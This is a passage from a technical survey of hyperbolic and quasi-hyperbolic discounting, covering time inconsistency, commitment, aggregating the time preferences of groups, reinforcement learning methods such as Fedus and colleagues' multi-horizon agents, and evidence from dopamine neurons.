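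The harm can be large even if the bias is small. Let β = 0.9 and let the effort of a task grow by 10% a day. Doing it tomorrow always looks slightly better than doing it today, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so a naive person waits until the deadline. If the deadline is 30 days away, the task then takes more than 17 times the original effort. A sophisticated person would wait one day but not two, so she delays by at most a day.

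If a reward grows at the same rate, the naive person waits until the day before the deadline and gets almost 16 times the original amount. The sophisticated person takes the original amount at once, because she knows that she would give in on the day before the deadline, and therefore also on the day before that, and so on back to the first day. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this reasoning to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who know when the game will end have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in any earlier round.

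We need a standard to judge whether foresight helps or harms someone, but her successive selves disagree about what is better. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly avoid this problem by comparing outcomes that all the selves rank the same way. Where they can't, they judge by what she would want for her future behaviour if she considered it well in advance.

### Paying for fewer choices

In the gym example, the sophisticated agent gives up a plan worth 1 because it predicts that its later self won't exercise. It would therefore pay for a contract that penalizes members who don't turn up. After the agent buys the membership, exercising is worth −1, so any penalty above 1 is enough to make it exercise, and it never pays the penalty. At the start, it would pay up to 1 for this contract on top of the membership fee, or up to 6 in the quasi-hyperbolic version.

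This is commitment, which means paying to restrict one's own later choices. An exponential discounter would pay nothing for the restriction itself, because its later self already does what it wants. A naive agent would also pay nothing, because it wrongly believes the same, and a resolute agent doesn't need the restriction. The contract must be hard to cancel. After buying the membership, the agent would pay up to 1 to be released, so a cancellation fee of 0.50 would make the contract useless.

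O'Donoghue and Rabin take the existence of Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that people are partly sophisticated. But many people predict that they will resist tempting food or stop smoking tomorrow, and then don't. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that people probably know they will be present-biased in the future but tend to underestimate how much.

Partial foresight can be worse than none. Suppose δ = 1 and someone's β is 0.4, but she believes it will be 0.5 when the time comes. She expects to skip the gym unless there is a penalty above 1, so she buys the membership with a penalty of 2. When the time comes, exercising is worth −16 + 0.4 × 30 = −4 to her, so she stays at home and pays the penalty. She loses 3 in total, while a fully naive person, who would not have agreed to the penalty, loses only the fee of 1.

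### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation gives each state a single value, which the later self uses to choose and the earlier self multiplies by γ to make its own choice. This works only if both selves rank the later actions in the same way. In the gym example, exercising is worth −1 to the agent that has just bought the membership, but the same two rewards are worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2 to the agent deciding whether to buy, and multiplying −1 by a positive discount factor cannot give +2.

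We can still solve a bounded task backwards, but we have to separate the value that determines a choice from the value that earlier selves give to its consequences. Under general discounting, the second value needs a separate entry for every possible distance. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs only one, because all rewards after the current one have weights proportional to δ^t. Let V(s) be the value of the later selves' actual behaviour from state s, discounted exponentially with δ. The current self chooses the action that maximises

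r(s, a) + βδ E[V(s′)],

and the value passed back to earlier selves is r(s, a) + δ E[V(s′)] for the chosen action, without the β.

The same property makes the resolute plan simple. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) proves that the best plan, judged from the start, is one special first action followed by the ordinary exponential policy for δ. In its example, a shop can hold two items and faces random daily demand, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.9. On the first day, the manager should order one item if the shop is empty and nothing otherwise. From the second day on, she should always restock to two. A naive manager applies the first-day rule every day. If she starts with an empty shop, she never stocks more than one item, although each day she intends to stock two from the next day on.

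### Finding an equilibrium when there is no last step

When a task never ends, an agent can't plan by working backwards from its last self, because there isn't one. Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, discuss a small example with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8. The agent is either idle or ready. When ready, it earns 17 and becomes idle. When idle, it can prepare, which earns 0 and makes it ready at the next step, or dawdle, which earns 2 but makes it ready only half the time.

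If the agent expects to prepare whenever it is idle in future, preparing now is worth 18.9 and dawdling now is worth 19.0, so it dawdles. A naive agent reasons this way every time, so it always dawdles, which is worth less than 17. But if the agent expects always to dawdle in future, preparing now is slightly better. So neither fixed rule is an equilibrium, which is a policy that no self wants to depart from on its own. The equilibrium is to toss a fair coin each time, because both actions are then worth exactly 18. This is still worse than always preparing, which is worth 18.9 from the idle state. An equilibrium can persist even if every self would prefer a different policy that they all adopted together.

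Policy iteration, a standard method that computes the values of a policy, switches to the best action in each state, and repeats, also fails on this example. Starting from "always prepare", it switches to "always dawdle" and back, forever. Cao and Wang study a smoothed version, in which a bonus for randomness makes each self randomize its actions. They prove that the method converges rapidly to a unique equilibrium of the smoothed game if discounting is strong enough. If discounting is weak, it can alternate between two policies even when there is only one equilibrium. A smaller bonus brings the smoothed game closer to the original, but the proof then requires stronger discounting.

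Eshwar and colleagues instead learn an equilibrium from sampled transitions, without knowing the transition probabilities. Their algorithm keeps two numbers for each state-action pair. One, W(s, a), estimates the quasi-hyperbolic Q-value under the current policy. The other is a score, and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

After observing reward r and next state s′, the algorithm samples the next action a′ from the current policy, observes its reward r′, and moves W(s, a) a little towards

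r − (1 − β)δr′ + δW(s′, a′).

The middle term corrects for the change of viewpoint. W(s′, a′) counts r′ in full because r′ is immediate for the next self, so δW(s′, a′) gives it weight δ. The current self gives it weight βδ, and subtracting (1 − β)δr′ removes the difference. Later rewards already have the right weights.

The algorithm then raises the score of each action whose W is above the policy's average in that state and lowers the others. The step size for W shrinks towards zero relative to the step size for the scores, so the policy can settle on the actions that currently look best before the estimates of W change much. In the coin toss example, whenever the policy favours one action, the estimates shift towards favouring the other, and in the idealised dynamics this continues until the two estimates are equal.

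Eshwar and colleagues prove that the estimates stay bounded and that, if the estimates and the policy both converge, the limit is an equilibrium with the correct Q-values, but they do not prove that the algorithm converges. The algorithm needs a table with an entry for every state and action, and a simulator that can sample all of them in every round. They tested it on a shop like the one above with a capacity of two items, where it found several equilibria.

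Probably no method is fast on every planning problem in which preferences change over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* considers endless tasks and treats the agent at each step as a separate self, which discounts exponentially with its own discount factor. An equilibrium among these selves always exists, but computing one is EXPTIME-hard, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

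Even unlimited computing power would not always give a single prediction of what a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agent will do. The economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied how such an agent saves in a standard model of economic growth and found a continuum of equilibria, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) recounts. How much the agent saves today depends on how much it expects to save later, and many different expectations can be self-fulfilling.

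## Why discount curves may be hyperbolic: unknown risks and mixed groups

Hyperbolic discounting makes planning harder, so it needs an explanation. A leading explanation is that a hyperbola is an average of exponential curves with different rates. The rates may differ because one agent is unsure about the risks it faces, or because a group contains people who differ in patience. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the passage of time gives the agent new evidence only in the first.

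### Averaging over an unknown risk

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that discounts only because a reward may disappear before it arrives. As before, a known hazard rate λ gives a survival probability of e^(−λt) and so an exponential curve. Now suppose the agent knows that λ is constant but not how large it is. Its belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so it considers low hazards more likely than high ones. The probability that the reward survives is the average of e^(−λt) over this belief:

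d(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integrals run from 0 to infinity. This is the hyperbolic discount function, and k is the expected hazard.

The curve flattens because rewards with high hazards tend to disappear first. Among many rewards with different hazards, the number of survivors falls quickly at first, then more slowly because those that remain mostly have low hazards.

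Other beliefs about the hazard produce different discount curves. The table uses results from Fedus and colleagues and Schultheis and colleagues, adjusted so that the expected hazard is k for each belief. The last two columns use k = 0.1.

| Belief about λ | Discount function | Weight at t = 10 | Weight at t = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly k | e^(−kt) | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2k | (1 − e^(−2kt))/(2kt) | 0.43 | 0.10 |
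| Gamma with mean k and shape m | (1 + kt/m)^(−m) | 0.44 (m = 2) | 0.08 (m = 2) |
| Exponential with mean k | 1/(1 + kt) | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The gamma family includes the exponential belief at m = 1 and approaches certainty as m grows. Distant rewards get more weight under every uncertain belief in the table than under certainty. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, describe a common shortcut of replacing the hyperbola with an exponential curve at the mean hazard, so that γ = e^(−k). At t = 50, this makes the weight about 25 times too small.

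### What the agent learns when the reward survives

This derivation gives the agent's weights at one moment. Whether its preferences reverse depends on how the weights change later. If the reward is still there at time s, high hazards have become less likely. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its belief by e^(−λs), the probability of surviving this long under each hazard. The result is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)), which is again an exponential distribution, with mean

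1/(1/k + s) = k/(1 + ks).

The agent therefore still discounts hyperbolically, but with a smaller k. A reward a further time τ away now has weight

1/(1 + kτ/(1 + ks)) = (1 + ks)/(1 + k(s + τ)) = d(s + τ)/d(s).

These are the original weights, all divided by d(s). Their ratios are unchanged, so the agent keeps to its original plan.

In the earlier choice between 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days, a person with k = 1 per day planned to wait for the 110. If both offers still stand on day 30, her k has fallen to 1/31. The 110 is worth 110/(1 + 1/31), or 106.6, so she waits as planned. She takes the 100 only if she goes back to k = 1.

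*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proves more generally that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is time consistent if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk. Such an agent's discount curve may therefore look hyperbolic at any one moment without its preferences reversing later. Halevy also notes that in all the experiments he knew of, participants answered questions at a single time, so the results could not distinguish such an agent from an inconsistent one. In the later experiment on tedious work, participants answered twice and postponed tasks when the day came, which uncertain risk with proper updating cannot explain.

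Preferences reverse only if the agent restarts its discount curve, as Rasmusen (2008) also argues in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*. Restarting would be a reasonable response to risk if the hazard were redrawn at random at every step, because past survival would be no guide to future survival. But the probability of surviving each step would then be 1/(1 + k), and the probability of surviving t steps would be (1/(1 + k))^t, which is exponential. No consistent belief about risk can therefore justify both a hyperbolic curve and restarting it at every moment.

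People might still restart out of habit. Halevy suggests that they may apply a rule in the laboratory that they learned from broken promises elsewhere, and cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often once they had more trust in the person making the promise. Habit seems more plausible than a considered belief. The Shanghai students, on average, halved the value of a reward over about 52 days. If this reflected a belief about risk, they would have to expect half of all promised payments to fail in that time. Discount rates also fell with delay when people could see their future vouchers in their accounts.

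The risk of death is a still less likely explanation, because an adult's risk rises with age. Halevy shows that a person's estimate of her own risk can still fall if she starts out unsure how frail she is and treats her survival as evidence that she is less frail. With an exponential prior, this requires her expected initial hazard to exceed the rate at which ageing raises it. Adult mortality doubles roughly every eight years, a growth rate of almost 9% a year, so a young adult would have to expect an annual risk of death of about 9%. That is far too high, although a belief that frailty varies enormously between people would lower the risk she would have to expect.

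### Not knowing when the reward will come

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, look for a mechanism that does make preferences reverse. Under Sozou's model, a person does not switch from her plan as the date approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin claim that she grows more determined to keep to it, but the ratio between the values of her two options stays the same, as Halevy's result implies.

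In their own model, the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can wait beside a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but cannot watch both. The blackberries are worth more but should ripen later. Either crop may ripen early, and crows may strip the bush, with a known and constant chance per unit of time.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 1 and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 1.25 and should ripen on day 20. Each crop has a 4% chance of ripening each day before its expected date, and the hazard from crows is 0.05 per day. The table shows the expected values if neither crop has ripened yet.

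| Time | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Day 5 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| Day 6 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Just before day 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The bird prefers the blackberries at first but switches to the raspberries soon after day 5. Each day of waiting brings both expected dates closer, but it also removes some of the chance of an early crop. Losing that chance lowers the value of the larger reward more, so the blackberries gain value more slowly. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that this happens under fairly broad conditions. The main requirement is that the later reward's chance of arriving early is not too far below the earlier reward's. If only the raspberries could ripen early, waiting in vain would make them less attractive.

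This switch is not a mistake, and on day 0 the bird would not want to prevent it, because it switches only if the blackberries have failed to ripen early. Yet animals do sometimes restrict their own choices. Dasgupta and Maskin suppose that this happens because evolution has given animals urges that suit typical uncertainty but can mislead them in unusual situations. In experiments by Howard Rachlin, Leonard Green and George Ainslie, pigeons chose between a small early reward and a larger later one, and could switch before the small one arrived. Pecking a third key removed the option to switch. Few pigeons used this key often at first. Those that came to use it were mostly birds that had often switched from the larger reward to the smaller, and many of them then kept the larger reward. This fits the idea that the birds learned to block an urge that did not suit the experiment.

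However, the absence of early rewards cannot by itself explain why blocking the switch helped them. If no berries ever ripened early in the example, the raspberries would be worth 0.61 at the start and the blackberries 0.46. The bird's first choice, the blackberries, would then be a mistake, and switching to the raspberries would correct it. Committing to the larger reward helps only if the laboratory also differs from the wild in some other way, such as having no crows.

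### When the average is over people

Now suppose two people share every reward and give equal weight to each other's values. One has γ = 0.9 and the other γ = 0.5, so the group's discount function is

d(t) = (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2.

A delay from now to the next step multiplies the group's weight by 0.70. A delay from step 10 to step 11 multiplies it by about 0.90, because the impatient person gives almost no weight to either date and the ratio depends almost entirely on the patient person's weights. The group prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.25 one step later, which it values at only 0.875. But it currently prefers 1.25 at step 11 to 1 at step 10. If it averages its members' weights again at step 10, treating that step as the present, it will choose the 1 instead, even though neither member's preferences have reversed.

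If discount rates in a large group follow an exponential distribution, the group's average discount curve is exactly hyperbolic. In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman used this reasoning to argue that governments should apply lower discount rates to more distant costs and benefits. He asked 2,160 economists what rate to use for long-term projects. Their answers averaged about 4% a year, with a standard deviation of about 3%, and roughly followed a gamma distribution. Averaging the discount curves for these rates gives a curve whose rate falls from 4% to about 1.2% after a century. A benefit a hundred years away then has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.02 at a constant 4%.

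Halevy points out that this approach leads to inconsistent choices. An agent facing an unknown hazard can treat survival as evidence that the hazard is low, and this updating keeps its plans consistent. But if people differ in how patient they are, the passing of ten years is not evidence that the patient ones were right, so it doesn't justify changing their weights. If the group keeps the weights equal, its plans change.

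*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that this problem is general. If members' time preferences differ at all, any method of combining their utilities must be time inconsistent if it has no dictator and is Pareto efficient, meaning it never passes up an option that would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Adding up utilities always produces present bias. In the paper's experiments, participants acted as planners for others. Three quarters showed present bias, fewer than 2% were time consistent, and about a third behaved as if they were adding up utilities. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Time Preferences* applies the same argument to one person made up of several "personalities", so present bias in an individual could come from combining motives that are each consistent.

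Voting doesn't solve the problem, because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people with different discount factors vote on three streams of payments, which they value as follows.

| Payments | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 66 now and 100 after two steps | 91 | 115 | 147 |
| B: 18 now and 140 after one step | 88 | 116 | 144 |
| C: 165 after one step | 82.5 | 115.5 | 148.5 |

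A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

### What a consistent group has to remember

A group can avoid inconsistency if it does not recompute its average at each step. *Collective intertemporal choice* separates time consistency from time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same when all dates move by the same amount. A single exponential discounter has both properties, but a group with mixed preferences can keep time consistency by giving up time invariance. If our two people fix their average weights to calendar dates at the start, they still wait for the 1.25 when step 10 arrives.

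Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, studies how a group whose members have different time preferences can combine them consistently in an MDP. He assumes that each member and the group satisfy the axioms of expected utility and are dynamically consistent, and that the group is indifferent between two plans whenever every member is. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that, for two members with values V₁ and V₂, the group's value must be w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant, with the same weights in every state.

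Each person discounts their own value from the next step onward, so the future part of the sum is w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. If the group has its own discount factor γ, this part must also equal γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂). Since V₁ and V₂ can vary separately, the two expressions can match only if γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. People with different discount factors therefore cannot have a consistent joint reward function that depends only on the current state and action.

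The group can solve this by multiplying each person's weight, after each step, by that person's discount factor for the step. This has the same form as the Bayesian update for an unknown hazard, which multiplies the weight of each possible hazard rate λ by e^(−λ). Adding the current weights to the state, one number per person, makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. If all the discount factors are constant, it is enough to add the number of steps that have passed, because the weights depend only on that number.

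Pitis illustrates this with a person who chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever is worth 3.00, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.20, which makes it the best plan. But if the person adds up the two values from scratch each day, the best plan always starts with play, so she never works and ends up with 1.00. With updated weights, play on the second day counts for 0.25 and work for 0.27, so she starts working as planned.

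### Serving people with different time preferences

The same problem arises for an AI system that serves several people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot working for Alice and her husband Bob. Suppose Alice has γ = 0.9 and Bob has γ = 0.5. If the robot weights them equally and replans at every step, it will be present-biased even though neither of them is. If it updates the weights to stay consistent, Alice's wishes will count about 357 times as much as Bob's after ten steps. Bob would hardly have minded this at the start, when he gave little weight to rewards ten steps away, but at step 10 he cares about that step's rewards in full.

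The first step is to ask why their discount factors differ. If Bob discounts more because he thinks the robot is likely to break down, he and Alice disagree about a fact. The robot can then estimate the risk and use the same estimate for both, which removes the conflict if their tastes are otherwise the same. If their tastes differ, the robot's designer has to decide how far the original agreement should bind them. Staying consistent with that agreement lets the preferences held at the start control all later decisions, which is hard to defend when preferences change or new people arrive.

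Pitis proposes a compromise, which he calls historical discounting. At each step, the system takes the weight that consistency requires and moves it part of the way back to the person's current starting weight:

new weight = η × (old weight × γ_person/γ_group) + (1 − η) × starting weight.

At η = 1 the system is fully consistent, and at η = 0 it starts over every time. With starting weights of 1, a group discount factor of 0.9 and η = 0.9, Alice's weight stays at 1 and Bob's settles at 0.2 instead of falling towards zero.

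With a high η, the first decision maker may lose very little. In one of Pitis's examples, a person choosing between work and play gradually comes to value play only once every ten days. At η = 1, the agent ignores this change, playing once and then working forever. At η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every ten days. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for the best plan. At η = 0, the agent plays for the first five days, and the value falls to 2.635.

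The axioms do not determine η, the starting weights or the group's own discount factor. Pitis treats the choice of the group's discount factor as an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

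## Training agents that do not discount exponentially

If a hyperbola is an average of exponential curves, an agent can learn hyperbolically discounted values by learning many exponentially discounted ones and averaging them. This is the most common way to train an agent with a hyperbolic discount function, because the standard learning algorithms work only with exponential discounting.

### Why temporal-difference learning needs a constant ratio

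Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), so it doesn't have to wait for the rewards that come after s′. In V(s′), a reward t steps away from s′ has weight d(t). The same reward is t + 1 steps away from s, so its weight in V(s) has to be d(t + 1). Multiplying V(s′) by a single number corrects all the weights only if d(t + 1)/d(t) is the same for every t, which makes d exponential.

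With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) is 1/2 for the first step, 2/3 for the second and 3/4 for the third. Suppose one next state gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 3 after two steps. Both states have a value of 1. From one step earlier, however, the first reward is worth 1/2 and the second 3/4. An agent that has stored only the two values cannot recover this difference.

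If an engineer multiplies V(s′) by d(1) = 1/(1 + k) at every step, a reward t steps away gets weight (1/(1 + k))^t, which is exponential discounting. She could instead wait until each episode ends and apply the hyperbolic weights directly to the rewards, but this requires complete episodes and usually gives noisier estimates.

For a single reward of known size R, the value itself reveals the delay. Hyperbolic values then satisfy

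V(s) = [1 − kV(s)/R] V(s′),

so the agent can discount by the factor in brackets. Kobayashi (2021), in *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework*, adapts a rule of this kind that William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed in 2010. Most tasks have many rewards, so he replaces R with the average reward plus a tenth of its standard deviation. In 50 runs per condition, the agent did better than one with γ = 0.99 at balancing a pole on a cart, but worse at swinging up a two-jointed arm. With rewards of different sizes, a low value may mean a small reward soon or a large one later. Schultheis and colleagues therefore object that such rules cannot find the best policy for a particular discount function.

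### Learning many discount factors at once

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built an agent out of many "micro-agents", each with its own discount factor. Every micro-agent discounted exponentially, but the agent as a whole behaved hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues developed this idea into an algorithm for deep neural networks. It has four steps:

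1. Choose k and a set of discount factors γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γₙ.
2. Learn a separate Q-value for each γᵢ by ordinary temporal-difference learning. One network processes the input, and a small output layer for each γᵢ predicts its Q-values.
3. Multiply each Q-value by w(γᵢ) = (1/k)γᵢ^(1/k − 1) and by the gap to the next discount factor, γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ.
4. Add up the results for each action and take the action with the largest sum.

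The weights come from Sozou's average over unknown hazards. Substituting γ = e^(−λ) turns that average into

∫ (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1) γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The sum in step 4 approximates the integral with a row of rectangles.

The approximation needs many values of γ close to 1. With k = 0.05, the weight on each γ is 20γ^19, so 88% of the total weight lies above γ = 0.9 and 18% above 0.99. But learning is least stable when γ is close to 1, so Fedus and colleagues cap the largest γ. The cap mainly affects distant rewards. If the integral stops at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away gets only 30% of its hyperbolic weight.

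Fedus and colleagues prove that the averaging is exact for a fixed policy. But ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will later take the best actions for the γ being used, and these can differ from one γ to another. In the gym example, k is 1 and all discount factors have equal weight. If each γ has its own Q-learner, those with γ above 0.53 value buying the membership as if the agent will then exercise, and the others as if it will go home. The average of their values for buying is 1.76, although the best plan is worth only 1. After the purchase, the average value of exercising is −1, so the agent goes home, as the naive agent does.

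### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tested their method on Pathworld, a task in which the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i, so longer paths yield more in total but less per step. The agent trains without any hazard, using hyperbolic discounting in its place. In each test episode, it faces a constant hazard that it cannot observe, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k = 0.05.

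The expected reward of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table compares it with the values assigned by two agents that discount exponentially. The first uses γ = e^(−0.05), or about 0.951, which would be correct if the hazard always equaled its mean.

| Path | Steps | True expected reward | Value at γ = 0.951 | Value at γ = 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.81 |
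| 3 | 9 | 2.07 | 1.91 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 1.43 | 2.66 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.14 | 0.99 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

Paths 4 and 5 tie for the highest expected reward. The agent with γ = 0.951 chooses path 3, which yields about 7% less reward on average. The agent undervalues the longer paths because it does not account for episodes in which the hazard is low.

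With γ tuned to 0.975, the agent chooses path 4, but most of its other values are still wrong. If only paths 1 and 10 were open, it would choose path 1, which is worth 0.95, over path 10, which is worth 1.67. Its mean squared error over all the paths is 0.566, the lowest that Fedus and colleagues report for any single discount factor, compared with 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent.

In this comparison, the hyperbolic agent has the correct distribution of hazards. When Fedus and colleagues gave it k = 0.1 instead of 0.05, its error rose to 0.493, and with k = 0.025 it rose to 0.814, higher than the tuned exponential agent's. When they drew the hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, against 0.266 for an exponential agent with γ = 0.975. Most of the advantage therefore depends on knowing how the hazard varies.

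Pathworld also never tests time consistency, because the agent makes only one decision. Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents would all choose the same path. Suppose instead that path 5 has an exit after ten steps that pays 3. At the start, the exit is worth 3/1.5 = 2 and the end of the path 2.22, so the agent plans to walk past the exit. If it applies the same weights again at the exit, the reward of 5 is 15 steps away and worth 5/1.75 = 2.86, which is less than 3, so it takes the exit.

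That is a mistake, because the end of the path is worth 3.33 after a Bayesian update on having survived ten steps. The agent could make this update by multiplying each weight w(γ) by γ^10, and it would then keep to its plan.

### What improved the Atari scores

Fedus and colleagues also tried their method on 19 randomly chosen games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console whose games were then a standard test for reinforcement learning. They added it to Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, and ran each game three times. The hyperbolic agent beat the original Rainbow on 14 of the 19, sometimes by a wide margin.

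Unlike Rainbow, the new agent learned values for many discount factors and chose its actions hyperbolically. To separate the two effects, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned the same values but acted only on those for one fixed γ. It performed nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning values over several horizons. This works as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that helps a network learn useful features of its input.

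Hyperbolic choice unsurprisingly brought no further gain. Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help only if the agent doesn't know the hazard and has to choose between small early rewards and larger later ones. Atari games are stable and repetitive, so they contain little risk of this kind.

The auxiliary task improved C51, a simpler agent than Rainbow, on nine of ten games. But it combined poorly with Rainbow's method of replaying the experiences with the largest prediction errors, and scores fell on four of the ten games. Fedus and colleagues had averaged these errors over all discount factors, but early results suggested that using only the errors for the largest γ worked better.

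These experiments date from 2019, and later researchers have taken up both parts of the method. The dissertation *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning* revisits them with improved networks, adds a second parameter for sensitivity to delay, and reports that hyperbolic discounting may help several agents cooperate.

*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that learning several horizons is useful. In simulations of a spacecraft-landing game, extra discount factors worked as an auxiliary task. A 2023 preprint of the same work also reports a test in a small maze where most rewards were random and two were always 1. An agent with two discount factors made the right choices 94% of the time, compared with 83% for an agent with one. When experience is limited, a high γ is needed to detect a distant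 reward, while a low γ keeps later noise out of the estimate of a nearby one. The low γ again acts as a regulariser, but here the best γ depends on how far away the reward is.

### Adding a clock to the state

Schultheis and colleagues deal with the changing ratio directly. At t steps from the start, the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) is a known number, so the Bellman equation works again if the value depends on elapsed time as well as on the state:

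V(s, t) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + (d(t + 1)/d(t)) E[V(s′, t + 1)] ].

They mainly study continuous time, where the hazard rate at time t takes the place of the ratio. Their discount function is

d(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−m),

which comes from a gamma-distributed belief about a constant hazard. Its expected hazard falls with time as λ(t) = m/(b + t). With m = 3 and b = 1, for example, it is 3 at the start and 0.5 after five units of time. If rewards continue forever, m has to be above 1 to keep values finite, which rules out the plain hyperbola (m = 1).

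For a state x that varies along a line, the continuous version of the Bellman equation is

λ(t)V = max over a of [ R + ∂V/∂t + f ∂V/∂x + ½g² ∂²V/∂x² ].

Here R is the reward rate, f is the speed at which action a moves the state, and g is the size of the random disturbances. The left side is the rate at which risk removes value. Under the best action, the current reward plus the expected growth of V equals this loss.

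This equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so a neural network approximates V. The algorithm samples random states and times, measures how far the two sides differ, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. It requires a model of how actions affect the state, whereas the method of Fedus and colleagues can learn from experience alone.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated problems. In the first, a person with a steady income either spends it for an immediate reward or invests it to earn interest later. The best policy is to spend at first, when the risk of dying soon may be high, and to invest after surviving for a while. In the second, an agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a large reward further away on the other. It collects the small reward first and later sets off for the large one.

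Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but they go in the opposite direction from human reversals, in which people give up a larger reward as a smaller one gets closer. The agent also plans the switches from the start and is time consistent, because the ratios between its weights never change.

Schultheis and colleagues criticise the policy of Fedus and colleagues as static, and it does always take the same action in the same state, however much time has passed. But an agent with such a policy can still depart from its own plan, as the exit in Pathworld shows. The main difference between the methods is that the agent of Fedus and colleagues restarts its discount curve at every step, while that of Schultheis and colleagues never does.

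### Estimating a discount function from switches

The same equation can also be used in reverse, to estimate someone's discounting from their behavior. Unlike most work on inverse reinforcement learning, Schultheis and colleagues take the rewards as known and infer the discount parameters m and b.

The data are the moments at which a person switches from one action to another. The first action has the higher Q-value just before a switch and the second has the higher Q-value just after it, so the two Q-values must be equal at the switch. The algorithm looks for values of m and b that bring the two actions' Q-values as close together as possible at all the observed switches. A second neural network estimates how V changes with m and b, and the algorithm uses these estimates to determine which way to adjust m and b.

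For example, suppose someone can choose on any day between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 a day later. With m = 3 and b = 1, she takes the 1 until day 2.85 and waits for the 2 after that. But she would also switch on day 2.85 with m = 5 and b = 3.88. Estimating both parameters requires observing at least one more switch, for example with a different pair of rewards.

On simulated data with noise added to the switching times, the estimates mostly moved towards the true parameters. Schultheis and colleagues did not test the method on people. The method assumes that the person acts optimally and updates her beliefs about the hazard, so it would give wrong estimates for someone whose discount curve restarts every day. An observer must also know when the person's discount curve started, because the same choice implies different parameters on day 3 and day 300.

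### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

Animal brains may also learn with many discount factors at once. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain seem to signal the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). When an unexpected cue is reliably followed by a reward, the value jumps at the cue and the neurons fire in a burst. The burst's size should depend on the discounted value of the reward, so researchers can estimate a neuron's discount function by varying the delay between cue and reward.

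Masset and colleagues trained eight mice to associate four odours with water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Fifty dopamine neurons responded clearly enough to analyse. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined slowly as the delay grew. The neurons' estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

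An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. An earlier study found the opposite, but Masset and colleagues argue that it was probably biased because it used unannounced rewards to measure the response at zero delay, and surprise makes such responses unusually large.

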